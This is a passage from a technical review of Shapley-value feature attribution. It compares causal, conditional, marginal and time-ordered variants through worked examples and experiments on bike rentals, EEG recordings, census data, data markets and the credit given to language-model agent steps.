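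Someone who uses only orderings that put causes before their effects therefore gains nothing from the do-operator unless they suspect hidden common causes. If all orderings have equal weight, the do-operator also matters in a simple causal chain when the model uses the cause as an input, as in the example with f = x₁ + 2x₂.

### Two identical columns

Frye and colleagues used features that determine each other exactly to argue against symmetry. Causal Shapley values handle such features differently from conditional Shapley values. Suppose a dataset contains an original thermometer reading and a copy of it, both equal to 3, and three models all predict 6. The original's credit is listed first.

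| Model | Marginal | Conditional, equal weights | Causal, equal weights | Causes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the copy, 2x₂ | (0, 6) | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | (6, 0) |
| Reads the original, 2x₁ | (6, 0) | (3, 3) | (6, 0) | (6, 0) |
| Reads both, x₁ + x₂ | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | (4.5, 1.5) | (6, 0) |

The causes-first column is the same for the conditional and interventional functions. With equal weights on the orderings, the causal credit depends on which feature the model uses. Intervening on the copy does not change the original, so the copy gets no credit from a model that uses only the original. The original gets half the credit even from a model that uses only the copy, because intervening on the original also changes the copy.

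Anyone who believes the original should always get all the credit will not be satisfied with the first or last row. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) attributes the leftover credit to equal weighting, which includes situations where nobody has set the cause yet and the effect therefore does influence the output.

The example also shows a drawback of the interventional value function. To compute v({2}), we set the copy to 3 and let the original vary, which gives the model pairs of readings that never occur together. The three models agree on all real data, and their causal credits differ only because their outputs differ on these impossible pairs. Training on identical columns does not constrain a model's outputs there. The conditional value function avoids impossible cases, but the interventional one brings some of them back whenever a coalition contains an effect without its cause.

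If the two columns were instead separate thermometers measuring the same air, neither reading would cause the other, and the causal credits would equal the marginal ones.

### Partial causal knowledge and chain graphs

Few users can draw a complete causal graph, so Heskes and colleagues ask for less information. Users divide the features into groups and order the groups from causes to effects. For each group with several features, they also decide whether the features are correlated because of a hidden common cause or because they influence each other. The result is a causal chain graph, with arrows between the groups and undirected links inside them.

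For a coalition S and the remaining features R, the distribution of X_R after an intervention is a product with one factor per group τ:

P(X_{τ∩R} | X_{pa(τ)}) if a hidden cause links the members,

P(X_{τ∩R} | X_{pa(τ)}, x_{τ∩S}) if the members influence each other.

Here pa(τ) contains the features in the parent groups, with set values for those in S and sampled values for the rest. The factors differ only in whether the known members of a group affect the unknown ones. If the members share a hidden common cause, setting one breaks its link to the others, so its value does not affect them. Interventions on later groups can be ignored because effects do not change their causes. Interventions on earlier groups can be treated as observations because, by assumption, groups share no hidden common causes with each other.

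One can estimate v(S) from this formula in four steps:

1. Set the features in S to their values in the case being explained.
2. Go through the groups from causes to effects and draw the unknown members of each group from its factor.
3. Run the model on the completed case.
4. Repeat with new draws and average the predictions.

The pseudocode in the supplement departs from the formula in step 2. It draws the unknown members of a confounded group independently, although a hidden common cause still keeps them correlated. This makes no difference for a linear model, but for a model that multiplies two such features, the method would get the average prediction wrong even with no features set.

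The older methods are special cases of this formula. If all features form one group, the formula gives marginal Shapley values when they share a hidden common cause and conditional Shapley values when they influence each other. If every group has one feature, the formula reduces to the one for an ordinary causal graph.

Jullum and colleagues' shapr package for R and Python accepts the ordered groups and a yes-or-no confounding setting for each group. It supports several ways of estimating how features depend on each other, whereas the original software by Heskes and colleagues assumed a multivariate normal distribution. Causal values are available only with estimators that sample the missing features, and sampling in steps can require a lot of computing time with slower estimators.

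When nobody can supply even a partial order, some researchers try to learn the graph from data. *Causal SHAP* (2025) uses the PC algorithm, a standard method that infers arrows from patterns of statistical independence. It then discounts credits according to the estimated strength of the causal links and rescales them so they sum to the correct total.

### Two days at 13 degrees

Heskes and colleagues tested their method on daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C., in 2011 and 2012. They trained XGBoost, a model made of many small decision trees, on 80% of the days. The model used seven features: the number of days since the start of 2011, the cosine and sine of the time of year, temperature, how warm it felt, wind speed and humidity. They put the number of days first in the causal order, the two seasonal features second and the four weather features last. They assumed that the seasonal features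 share a hidden common cause and that the weather features influence one another.

Causal Shapley values attributed much more of the high summer rentals and low winter rentals to the season than marginal Shapley values did, which attributed the predictions mostly to temperature.

The difference is easiest to see by comparing two days in 2012 with similar temperatures and predictions. October 10 was cool for the time of year, at 13 degrees Celsius, and the model predicted 6,117 rentals. December 3 was warm for the time of year, at 13.27 degrees, and the model predicted 6,241.

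The marginal values explained the two days in nearly the same way, with most of the credit going to temperature. Asymmetric conditional values put heavy emphasis on the season. The causal values gave credit to both features and produced different explanations for the two days. The simple model 2x₂ shows the same pattern for the two days with a temperature of 1 from the earlier example, with season's credit first:

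| Method | Cool for the season (season 4) | Warm for the season (season −2) |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Conditional, causes first | (4, −2) | (−2, 4) |
| Causal, equal weights | (2, 0) | (−1, 3) |

Heskes and colleagues prefer the causal explanation because people tend to explain an event by comparing it with what would have been normal. For a December day, normal means December weather, but marginal values use the whole year as the baseline. This is a reason to reject marginal values, but not a reason to choose between the other two methods, since both take the season into account. The experiment has no correct answer to check the methods against, and Heskes and colleagues call for user studies.

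Their treatment of the season is also questionable. The cosine and sine together encode a date, so nobody can set one and leave the other free. On July 1, when the cosine is at its maximum, the sine must be zero. Under the assumed hidden common cause, however, setting the cosine doesn't constrain the sine, which can then take values that belong to other dates. Shapr can treat several columns as one feature, which would avoid this.

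Jullum and colleagues repeated the analysis with the same groups, and the asymmetric causal and asymmetric conditional values were almost identical. This is because, under the chain-graph formula, the two value functions can differ only when a coalition contains part of a confounded group. Only 20 of the 128 coalitions are feasible, and just two of those contain one seasonal feature without the other. Both asymmetric methods gave large credits to season and near-zero credits to temperature. The comparison did not include causal values with equal weights, the version that Heskes and colleagues favor for this example.

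The method matters less when features are only weakly related. In data on Alzheimer's disease, Heskes and colleagues found that marginal and causal values were quite similar. Asymmetric causal values gave more weight to APOE4, a gene variant that affects the brain protein amyloid beta, because they assigned the gene all the credit for its effect through that protein.

Others have since used causal Shapley values in health research. Bucur's *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values* mentions a study of socioeconomic conditions and the spread of COVID-19 that considered three plausible partial graphs instead of just one.

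### Explaining the outcome instead of the prediction

A streaming company may want to know how sales calls, discounts and software bugs affect whether customers stay. It can record what customers do, but it has no function that returns the true outcome for any inputs it likes. Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, therefore put the real outcome Y in place of the prediction:

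v(S) = E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ].

The Shapley values of this function are called **do-Shapley values**. They equal causal Shapley values if Y is the output of a model. The two are also equal when a model has learned the expected outcome exactly and no hidden variable affects both the outcome and a feature.

In the earlier job-training example, motivation is the hidden variable. A model whose only input is enrollment predicts 76% for a participant, compared with an average of 60%, so the causal Shapley value of enrollment is 16 percentage points. The do-Shapley value of enrollment is zero because the program has no effect.

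Jung and colleagues prove that do-Shapley values are the only attributions satisfying four axioms. The credits must add up to the effect of setting all features, measured relative to the average outcome. A feature that never affects the outcome gets no credit, and two features with the same effects get the same credit. The credits in any coalition should also sum to approximately the effect of setting its features, as judged by weighted least squares. Since the axioms already refer to interventions, they give no independent reason to choose an interventional value function.

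The credits explain the expected outcome for a case, not the outcome that occurred. If the expected number of rentals is 6 above average and the actual number is 7 above, the credits leave one rental unexplained. In *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025) show that this remainder is exactly the credit of the random noise in Y, if the noise is additive and no hidden variable affects both Y and a feature.

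### Can the data determine the credits?

We can always run a prediction model on new inputs, but the available data may not determine how an intervention would change a real outcome. A quantity is identifiable if the causal graph and unlimited observational data determine it. In the job-training example, if nobody recorded motivation, the same data could come from a useless program that attracts motivated people or from a useful program that attracts a typical mix of people, so the effect of enrollment is not identifiable.

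This question arises for each of the 2ⁿ coalitions used to compute do-Shapley values. Jung and colleagues found that the answer is yes for every coalition if no chain of hidden common causes connects a variable to anything it directly affects. A program can check this condition in time proportional to n³. If the condition fails, the credits may still be identifiable.

Witter and colleagues later proved that the do-Shapley values are identifiable if and only if the effect of setting each single feature is identifiable. Standard algorithms can check this for one intervention at a time, so n checks, one per feature, are enough. Before this result, a user might spend hours on the computation and then reach a coalition whose value could not be identified from the data, which would invalidate all the earlier work.

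Identifiability still depends on the graph being right. If a user wrongly leaves out a hidden common cause, the graph can pass all n checks and still give the wrong attributions.

### Estimation without a formula for every coalition

Researchers usually estimate an identifiable effect by deriving an estimand, a formula that expresses the effect in terms of the observed data. Jung and colleagues used this approach to develop three estimators. One reweights the observed cases, one uses regression, and the third combines the two and remains accurate if either component is wrong. In simulations with three features, they compared each method's ranking of the features with the true ranking. On three graphs, the correlations were 1.0, 0.8 and 0.93 for the combined estimator and −0.28, −0.74 and 0.52 for conditional Shapley values.

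Different coalitions can need different estimands, each with its own fitted models, which becomes impractical for larger graphs. Parafita and colleagues avoid this by training a single causal model that follows the known graph and reproduces the observed data. To compute v(S), they fix the features in S, simulate the rest and average the outcome. If v(S) is identifiable, the graph and the observed distribution determine its value, so any model that matches both gives the right answer, even if its mechanisms differ from the true ones.

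They tested this on artificial data with known credits, in 30 runs of 1,000 cases each. Models that fit the data better also estimated the credits better. Flexible neural models did well, including when one common cause was hidden, while a linear model did poorly. Unlike the combined estimator, this approach is not guaranteed to withstand errors in part of the model. Such errors can grow as the simulation moves from causes to effects.

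### Coalitions with the same value

Many interventions are redundant. In the chain A → B → Y, setting A cannot change Y once B is set, so v({A, B}) = v({B}). More generally, a feature in a coalition is redundant if every path of arrows from it to Y passes through another member. Removing all such features leaves what Parafita and colleagues call an irreducible set. Their program reduces each coalition this way, stores its value and reuses it for every other coalition that reduces to the same set.

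The savings depend on how many features affect the outcome directly. In random graphs where each possible arrow was present with probability 0.1, the reduction eliminated about 90% of the coalitions as the graphs grew. With 100 features and 1,000 sampled orderings, the time to explain one case fell only from 26 minutes to about 21, because a random sample of so many possible coalitions contains few repeats.

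Witter and colleagues turned the same redundancy into an exact method. All coalitions that reduce to the same irreducible set form a class, and the Shapley value becomes a weighted sum with one term per class. In the chain 1 → 2 → 3 → Y, only the member closest to Y matters. Writing v₀ for no intervention and v₁, v₂ and v₃ for setting each feature alone, the credits are

φ₁ = (v₁ − v₀)/3,

φ₂ = (v₂ − v₀)/3 + (v₂ − v₁)/6,

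φ₃ = (v₃ − v₀)/3 + (v₃ − v₁)/6 + (v₃ − v₂)/2.

These formulas use four values of v instead of eight. The orderings still have equal weights, since the method only collects terms that share a value. For a chain of n features, the method needs n + 1 values instead of 2ⁿ.

The algorithm finds the classes without listing all coalitions. It starts from the full set of features and removes one nonredundant feature at a time. Each removal leads to another class, and repeating the process reaches all of them. The running time is proportional to the number of classes.

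If there are too many classes to evaluate, a second algorithm searches outward from the classes it has already found, so that every evaluation of v covers a new class. It then estimates the credits from these classes. Once it has evaluated every class, only rounding error remains. Conventional estimators still had noticeable errors after twice as many evaluations, because they kept drawing coalitions from classes they had already evaluated.

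Witter and colleagues counted the classes for 156 real datasets and often found far fewer than 2ⁿ. They learned the causal graphs from the data and treated them as correct, so the experiments measure the accuracy of the computation but not of the causal claims. The reduction in classes disappears when every feature affects the outcome directly, because no feature can then block another. This is usually the case when the outcome is the prediction of a model that takes every feature as input.

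## Orderings fixed by time

When features arrive in a known sequence, the number of coalitions is no longer a problem. A complete time order permits only one ordering, so there is nothing to average, and a recording with n steps needs only n + 1 values of v. The credit of step t is the gain from learning it after all the earlier steps:

φ_t = v({1, …, t}) − v({1, …, t − 1}).

*SPRM* (Bao, Ip et al., 2026) proves this as a lemma about the steps in a language model's reasoning, but the result holds for any features in a complete order.

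Banks make the same calculation without a time order when they explain why a forecast of loan losses has changed. In a procedure called a walk, an analyst starts from the old inputs, replaces them one at a time with the new ones and reruns the forecast after each replacement. Mei and Lin (2026) point out in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* that the steps always add up to the total change, but that the amount attributed to each input can depend heavily on the order. Replacing the loan portfolio before the economic scenario is no more correct than the reverse, so they turn to methods that don't depend on the order, starting with the Shapley value. With five inputs, the Shapley value needs 30 extra runs of the forecast, compared with four for a walk.

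### Cumulative credit and accuracy

Frye and colleagues show that the credits from a single ordering have a simple meaning when averaged over a dataset. Let A(S) be the model's accuracy when only the features in S are known, measured as in their census experiment by the average probability it assigns to the actual class. Averaging the credit of step t over all cases gives

Φ_t = A({1, …, t}) − A({1, …, t − 1}),

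and in the sum of the first t credits, the middle terms cancel:

Φ₁ + … + Φ_t = A({1, …, t}) − A(∅).

The cumulative credit is therefore the accuracy that the model gains from the features so far.

For example, suppose half of a clinic's patients have an infection, and the clinic tests each patient on three successive days. Each test is right 80% of the time, with independent errors, and the model gives the correct probability of infection for any set of results. Its accuracy in this sense is 50% with no tests, 68% with one, 76.5% with two and 83.1% with three, so the first, second and third tests get credits of 18, 8.5 and 6.6 percentage points.

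The same cancellation helps with feature selection, which normally requires training a new model for each candidate set of features. Suppose a user wants to keep the features in U and drop the rest, V. If every permitted ordering puts U before V, the credits of the features in U add up to A(U) − A(∅), and the credits of those in V add up to A(N) − A(U), which is the accuracy lost by dropping V.

Strictly, A(U) is the accuracy of the existing model when it has to average over the features in V. It equals the accuracy of an ideal new model trained only on U if the existing model has learned the true probabilities, P(y | x). Under the conditional value function, averaging these over the unknown features gives

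E[ P(y | X) | X_U = x_U ] = P(y | x_U),

which is exactly what the ideal new model would predict. An imperfect model can mislead the user. If it has overlooked an informative feature that is independent of the others, that feature adds nothing to A, although a new model might learn to use it. The method also doesn't avoid training altogether, because computing v requires a model of how the features depend on each other. But one such model serves for every choice of U.

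The credits of V measure the loss from dropping V, but this does not hold for U. At the clinic, the first test gets 18 points of credit, yet dropping it would lower accuracy by only 6.6 points, to the 76.5% that the other two tests give.

### One second of brain activity

Frye and colleagues tested the cumulative result on EEG recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity. Each recording lasts one second and has 178 time steps. Most epileptic seizures last 30 to 120 seconds, so a seizure is under way either for the whole recording or not at all. Their recurrent neural network, which reads the steps in sequence, classified 98.3% of the test recordings correctly. The two classes make up 80% and 20% of the data, so the baseline accuracy, calculated as for the census data, is about 68%. This leaves at most 32 percentage points to divide among the steps.

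With the steps in time order, the credits fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps (about a seventh of a second). The other 153 steps added little. The ordinary Shapley values were spread over the whole recording and varied by less than a factor of ten.

To check the cumulative credits, Frye and colleagues trained separate classifiers for each time step on only the data up to that step, and repeated the training five times. Their accuracies closely matched the cumulative time-ordered credits. This is good evidence for the method in a favorable case, since the network is 98.3% accurate and therefore close to the ideal model that the derivation assumes. The gap between credits and accuracies could be larger for a weaker model.

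The contrast with the ordinary Shapley values is harder to interpret because both v and w differ. According to the appendix, the ordinary Shapley values used the marginal value function and the time-ordered values used the conditional one. The census experiment separated the two changes by including conditional values with equal weights, but the EEG experiment did not include these.

Those missing values would probably have been spread out too. Each recording begins at an arbitrary moment, so no part of it is systematically more informative than another, and equal weights should not favor the beginning. The steep drop in the time-ordered credits, however, may depend on both changes. Under the marginal function, the first 25 steps of a seizure would be followed by 153 steps from unrelated recordings, most of them without seizures. When the network classifies this spliced recording, the early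 steps might receive much less credit.

### Credit for coming first

The arbitrary starting point also suggests an objection to the time-ordered credits. The first 25 steps may get nearly all the credit only because they come first. If the explanation revealed the steps from last to first, the final 25 would presumably get it instead. At the clinic this is certain, because the three tests are equally good and whichever comes first gets 18 points. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021) calls sequential attribution unfair for this reason and gives an example where the first of two features gets all the credit.

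The objection is decisive for some purposes but irrelevant for others. An engineer designing a seizure alarm can use the credits to choose how long it should wait before deciding, because they show that waiting beyond 25 steps gains little. A neurologist looking for the part of the signal that distinguishes a seizure would learn nothing from them, because they would identify the beginning of the recording wherever it started. Equal weights suit the neurologist's purpose better. *TempShap* (2026), a method for explaining time-series forecasts, keeps equal weights even though it treats each feature at each time as a separate player.

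Coming first can also be a disadvantage, as it was for age in the crime data. When two steps produce a result only in combination, the later one gets all the credit. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) addresses this problem when explaining why an AI agent failed. It estimates the probability of failure when some of the agent's steps are kept and the agent chooses the others again. It then averages over all orderings, which divides the blame equally between two steps that caused the failure only jointly.

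### Time order and causal order

Heskes and colleagues suggest that asymmetric values may be preferable when causality derives from a clear temporal order. An effect cannot precede its cause, so listing events in the order they happened never contradicts the true causal graph, even if the graph is unknown. If there are no hidden common causes, the conditional credits in that ordering equal the causal ones.

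They don't when the features share a hidden common cause. Suppose a barometer falls in the morning and it rains in the afternoon, both because of a weather front that the dataset does not record. A bike-rental model ignores the barometer and predicts 100 fewer rentals when it rains. Rain falls on 20% of all days, but on 60% of days with a low morning reading. Relative to the prediction for a dry day, v is −20 when nothing is known, −60 once the low reading is known and −100 once the rain is known. The credits are as follows.

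| Method | Barometer | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional, time order | −40 | −40 |
| Conditional, equal weights | −20 | −60 |
| Interventional, either weighting | 0 | −80 |

Moving the barometer's needle would not change the weather, so the barometer's causal credit is zero. The time order gives it half the total credit, twice as much as equal weights do. In this example, using the correct time order therefore moves the credits further from the causal ones than weighting all orderings equally.

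The EEG recordings have the same structure, since a seizure affects both the early and the late steps. Frye and colleagues describe their time order as a case of the distal weighting, which is meant to favor root causes. But the root cause in these recordings is the seizure, which the network has to predict. The first 25 steps get the credit because they contain evidence of the seizure, not because they cause it.

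The times in a dataset can also show when something was measured instead of when it happened. A blood test on a patient's third day in the hospital may reveal an infection that caused the fever recorded on the first day. Sorting these columns by date puts the effect before its cause.

Some models also respond to where a value appears in a sequence, such as whether a diagnosis comes early or late in a medical history. This position is part of the model's input and is separate from the order in which an explanation reveals the features. *OrdShap* (Hill, Hill et al., 2025) separates the effect of a feature's value from the effect of its position.

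### Copies after originals

The case for a fixed order is stronger when one contribution is made from another. In data valuation, the players are pieces of training data, and v(S) is the test accuracy of a model trained on the data in S. Lee and colleagues simulated a market with eight providers, each supplying 100 labeled images, for 800 players in total:

- Owner supplies original images.
- Anchor supplies altered versions of Owner's images, for instance rotated or blurred ones.
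- Four providers supply images from generative models trained on Owner's or Anchor's data.
- Copier supplies exact copies, half from Owner and half from Anchor.
- Poisoner copies in the same way but gives the images wrong labels.

Lee and colleagues compared ordinary Shapley values with the precedence value, which gives equal weight to every ordering that puts source data before the data derived from it. The model classifies an image using the 20 most similar training images. The results below are for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and are in percentage points of accuracy.

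| Provider | All orderings | Sources first |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | 9.6 | 52.7 |
| Anchor | 11.5 | 9.3 |
| Four generative models, total | 49.5 | 20.6 |
| Copier | 8.5 | −0.3 |
| Poisoner | 1.8 | −1.4 |

With all orderings, Copier gets nearly as much as Owner, and Owner gets less than Anchor or any of the four generative models, although all the other data derive from Owner's images. A copy added before its original is as useful as the original would have been in its place. A copy added after its original can also help, but only while the training set is small. With 100 images there are only about 10 per digit, fewer than the 20 neighbors the model uses, so an extra copy can displace a neighbor that shows the wrong digit.

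Owner's 52.7 points also include an advantage from coming first. Its images precede everything else in every permitted ordering, so its credit is the accuracy gained by training on them alone. The first 100 images usually raise accuracy much more than a later 100, even if the later ones are original.

The order must be detailed enough to protect everyone whose data others reuse. When Lee and colleagues put Owner first but left the other providers unordered, Anchor's credit fell to 4.7 points and Copier's rose to 0.7, because copies of Anchor's images could again come before Anchor in the order. The order also does not reliably expose bad data. On CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs, putting sources first lowered Copier's credit from 7.4 points to about −0.5, but Poisoner's was 0.4, slightly higher than the honest copier's.

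In *Rethinking Data Value*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) apply the precedence value to groups of contributions in a fixed sequence, so each group is credited with the accuracy it adds to the earlier ones. In 100 simulated markets, they added exact copies of the original data, which did not change the trained model. With equal weights on all orderings, the original data's credit fell to a half after one set of copies and to a third after two, but it did not change when the groups were kept in order. Equal weights also gave almost no credit to new data about an underrepresented class, even though these data improved the model.

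A fixed order also avoids the need to value impossible coalitions. Suppose a dataset adds *a* units of accuracy, and a service that checks its labels then adds *g* more. The ordinary Shapley value requires a value for the service without any data to check. If that value is zero, the data provider gets *a* plus half of *g*. If the order is fixed with the data first, that value isn't needed, and the data provider gets *a* and the service gets *g*.

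Assigning credit by training order is less clearly fair when two providers supply identical data for successive stages of training. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, the first dataset adds five units and the second adds one. They favor credits of five and one, whereas weighting both orders equally would give each provider three if the second dataset could also have added five on its own. Credits of five and one describe what each dataset added, but as payments they would reward the first provider for a place in the sequence that the developer may have chosen for unrelated reasons.

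### The steps of a language-model agent

An agent's steps also have a fixed order, and several training methods reward each step with what amounts to a single-ordering credit. In *CIGPO* (2026), an agent reads pieces of evidence one at a time, and the reward for each reading before the final turn is

log p(answer | question, evidence up to t) − log p(answer | question, evidence before t),

where "answer" is the correct answer. *TreeHCA* (2026) scores an agent's turns in much the same way, and *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, describes a related method based on the probability of completing the task. Because these differences telescope, spreading the same evidence over more turns does not increase their sum.

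Bao and colleagues argue that such differences make poor training labels because each depends on two estimated values. When a step's true gain is small, estimation errors can turn a positive credit negative. They instead move all the steps together from a blank baseline to their actual content and add up the model's sensitivity to each step along the way. This is a continuous counterpart of averaging over orderings.

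They trained a model on each kind of label to find the first error in a mathematical solution. On a 0–100 scale that combines finding errors with recognizing correct solutions, the model trained on single-ordering labels scored 35.5 and the one trained on their labels scored 50.2. However, their method also gave the question itself a share of the credit. Without that share, the model trained on their labels scored only 36.1, so the experiment is weak evidence against using the time order.

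## What happens when the assumed graph is wrong

A causal graph is usually someone's judgment, unlike the order of an agent's steps, which is recorded. The graph may have extra arrows, missing arrows, or arrows that point the wrong way. These mistakes can change the credits through the weights on the orderings, w, or through the value function, v. Only the interventional value function uses the graph, so with the marginal and conditional functions, mistakes in the graph can affect the credits only through w.

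### An arrow with no strength

Heskes and colleagues use an XOR example to show how a needless arrow can change the weights. XOR is a function of two binary features that equals 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Suppose the features are independent, each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a neural network has learned XOR perfectly. The average prediction is 1/2. For the input (0, 0), the prediction is 0, so the credits must add up to −1/2.

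Knowing one feature alone doesn't help predict whether the two match, so v({1}) and v({2}) are both 1/2. Whichever feature comes first contributes 0, and the other contributes −1/2. With equal weights on the two orderings, each feature gets −1/4.

Now suppose the user declares an arrow from X₁ to X₂, even though X₁ has no effect on X₂. The data and the network stay the same, but only the ordering with X₁ first is allowed, so the asymmetric values change to 0 and −1/2. An arrow in the other direction would make them −1/2 and 0. Causal Shapley values with equal weights stay at −1/4 each, because setting one feature still has no effect on the other.

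To vary the strength of the correlation, Heskes and colleagues give each matching pair a probability of (1 + ε)/4 and each differing pair (1 − ε)/4, so ε is the correlation between the features. With an arrow from X₁ to X₂, the credits for (0, 0) are as follows.

| Method | X₁ | X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Causal, equal weights | −1/4 | ε/2 − 1/4 |
| Causes first | 0 | ε/2 − 1/2 |

As ε shrinks to zero, the causal values approach those for the graph without the arrow, but the causes-first values don't. Heskes and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation, where they trained networks on 100 cases for each of several values of ε and averaged the credits over 100 runs. The two features' causal values were equal at ε = 0 and drifted apart slowly as ε grew, whereas their asymmetric values were already far apart at ε = 0. With 100 cases, a correlation below about 0.2 is not statistically distinguishable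 from zero at the 5% level, so a user often could not tell from such data whether the arrow belongs in the graph.

One reply is that an ordering represents direction or timing, not strength. If X₁ becomes known in the morning and X₂ in the evening, the expected prediction stays at 1/2 until the evening, then falls to 0. Credits of 0 for X₁ and −1/2 for X₂ describe this correctly, even though X₁ has no effect on X₂. The reply is weaker when the arrow represents only causation. If X₁ has no effect on X₂, the true graph has no arrow between them and allows both orderings, but even an arbitrarily weak effect would add an arrow and rule one ordering out.

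XOR is also an extreme case, because all the credit comes from the interaction between the features. If the features are independent and the model is additive, an unnecessary arrow in the assumed graph does not change the attributions.

### Mixing graphs and bounding the credits

When v does not depend on the graph, a user who is unsure of the graph can mix the distributions that the candidate graphs imply. This works because a credit is a weighted sum of contributions, which makes it linear in w. If one graph gives the distribution w₁ and has probability q, and another gives w₂, then

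φ_i(q w₁ + (1 − q) w₂) = q φ_i(w₁) + (1 − q) φ_i(w₂).

Mixing the distributions therefore gives the same result as averaging the credits. On the warm day from the bike-rental example, with the conditional value function, the causes-first credits are (4, 2) if season causes temperature and (0, 6) if temperature causes season. Someone who is 70% sure of the first graph would report (2.8, 3.2).

At even odds the mixture is (2, 4), the ordinary conditional Shapley values. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) also notes that conditional values equal the average over opposite arrows. So with two features, someone who wants to put causes first but has no idea which feature is the cause would weight both orderings equally.

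Averaging results over graphs can make it hard to see how much they differ from one graph to another, as with the thermometer reading and its copy. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) divides the uncertainty about a causal effect into the average uncertainty within each graph and the variation between graphs. Reporting results for a single graph leaves out the second part. Season's credit, for example, is 4 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, so it has an average of 2.8 and a standard deviation between graphs of about 1.8.

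Users who cannot assign probabilities to the graphs can still bound the credits. The weights are never negative and add up to one, so a feature's credit lies between its smallest and largest contributions across the admissible orderings. The credit reaches either limit when all the weight is on an ordering that gives that contribution. For the model 2x₂, where x₂ is temperature, the limits over both orderings are as follows.

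| Season | Temperature | Range of season's credit | Range of temperature's credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0 to 4 | 2 to 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 to 4 | −2 to 2 |
| −2 | 1 | −2 to 0 | 2 to 4 |

Temperature raises the prediction on the first and last of these days, regardless of the weights. On the middle day, which is cool for the season, temperature's credit can be positive or negative depending on the weights.

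The limits apply to each feature separately. Season and temperature can't both be at their maximum on the warm day, because their credits must add up to 6. The possible pairs lie on the line between (4, 2) and (0, 6). With more features, the possible credits fill the smallest convex region containing the contributions from every admissible ordering. Game theorists call this region the Weber set, and *Ensuring the boundedness of the core of games with restricted cooperation* (2011) extends the definition to games in which only some coalitions can form.

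The limits can be found by again grouping the orderings by predecessors, without listing every ordering. With 12 features and no rules, there are 479 million orderings but only 2,048 possible sets of predecessors for each feature, and every rule reduces that number.

### Changing the graph for the census data

Lee and colleagues tested how much the choice of graph matters by repeating the census experiment of Frye and colleagues with a different graph. They asked ChatGPT whether the original graph, which put four demographic features before the other eight, was reasonable and, if not, to propose something more realistic. ChatGPT proposed 26 arrows, including ones from education to occupation and from marital status to relationship. Lee and colleagues did not claim that this graph is causally correct.

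The detailed graph keeps 28 of the coarse graph's 32 pairwise ordering rules, drops the four that put race and native country before marital status and relationship, and adds 11 among the later features. These changes reduce the number of admissible orderings from 967,680 to 9,648. The credits differed noticeably between the two graphs, with equal weights on the admissible orderings and the same conditional value function.

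Next, they kept the detailed graph and moved one feature at a time from early to late in the ordering by raising its priority weight from 1/256 to 256, leaving the others at 1. Age, sex and race lost credit when they came later, while native country, relationship and occupation gained credit. Marital status and capital loss hardly changed.

Capital gain got more credit when it moved in either direction. Its average contribution to the probability of the correct answer depended on which of two other features the model already had.

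| Position of capital gain | Share of orderings | Contribution, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| After marital status, before capital loss | 39% | 1.66 |
| After both | 46% | 1.81 |
| Before both | 11% | 1.84 |
| After capital loss, before marital status | 4% | 2.04 |

Placing capital gain very early or very late in the ordering avoids the first position, where it contributes least. A user who tried only a few weights could easily miss a pattern like this, though the differences here are small.

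In the last test, Lee and colleagues changed the arrows themselves. They deleted, one at a time, the 12 of the 26 arrows that add a rule of their own, and also tried 20 single additions. They measured the shift in credits as the length of the change in the credit vector divided by the length of the original vector. Most single changes gave a shift below 5%, and the new credits had a correlation above 0.97 with the old ones. A few critical arrows had larger effects, as did deleting enough arrows to split the graph into two equal halves. The shifts closely followed the change in how often each feature came before each of the others.

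A shift below 5% is reassuring about the large credits but not the small ones. If two features have credits of 10 and 0.5, reducing the second to zero is a shift of just under 5%. The tests also never reversed an arrow, although it is easy to put an effect before its cause by mistake.

Lee and colleagues think a method should be sensitive to the graph. They compare the features to two people who both claim a major discovery, whose credit should change considerably depending on whether one of them made it earlier or they made it independently. The test is meant to find the arrows that matter most so that users can check them carefully. This use is sensible and answers part of the objection from XOR, since a large jump identifies an arrow that needs good evidence, although the test cannot show whether that arrow is correct.

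### A wrong graph in the value function

All these census tests kept v fixed. With the interventional function, a different graph can change v itself, and averaging over all orderings does not remove the error. For example, the model x₁ + 2x₂ uses both season and temperature and predicts 10 on the warm day. The table lists the model's causal credits under four causal structures that fit the same data, with season's credit first. As before, if the two features influence each other, setting one is assumed to have the same consequences as observing it.

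| Assumed structure | v({1}) | v({2}) | Equal weights | Causes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Season causes temperature | 8 | 6 | (6, 4) | (8, 2) |
| Temperature causes season | 4 | 9 | (2.5, 7.5) | (1, 9) |
| Hidden common cause | 4 | 6 | (4, 6) | (4, 6) |
| Each influences the other | 8 | 9 | (4.5, 5.5) | (4.5, 5.5) |

If season really causes temperature, reversing the arrow lowers season's credit from 6 to 2.5 under equal weights, and from 8 to 1 when causes come first. Equal weights halve the error in this example, but they still give the wrong feature the larger credit.

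Weighting all orderings equally can make the error from a wrong graph worse. In the XOR example, reversing the arrow swaps the two features' credits. This changes X₁'s credit by ε/2 under equal weights and by (1 − ε)/2 when causes come first, so equal weights are more sensitive to the reversal once ε exceeds 1/2. At ε = 0.8, the equal-weight credits change from (−0.25, 0.15) to (0.15, −0.25), and the causes-first credits change only from (0, −0.1) to (−0.1, 0). The two features match 90% of the time at this ε, so the average prediction is 0.1. Setting the effect leaves its cause unchanged, so the features no longer tend to match and the expected prediction rises to 0.5. The graph determines which feature gets credit for that rise.

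Heskes and colleagues say that symmetric values are "much less sensitive to model misspecifications" than asymmetric ones. Their example supports this claim for weak arrows that don't belong in the graph, but the claim can fail when a strong arrow points the wrong way.

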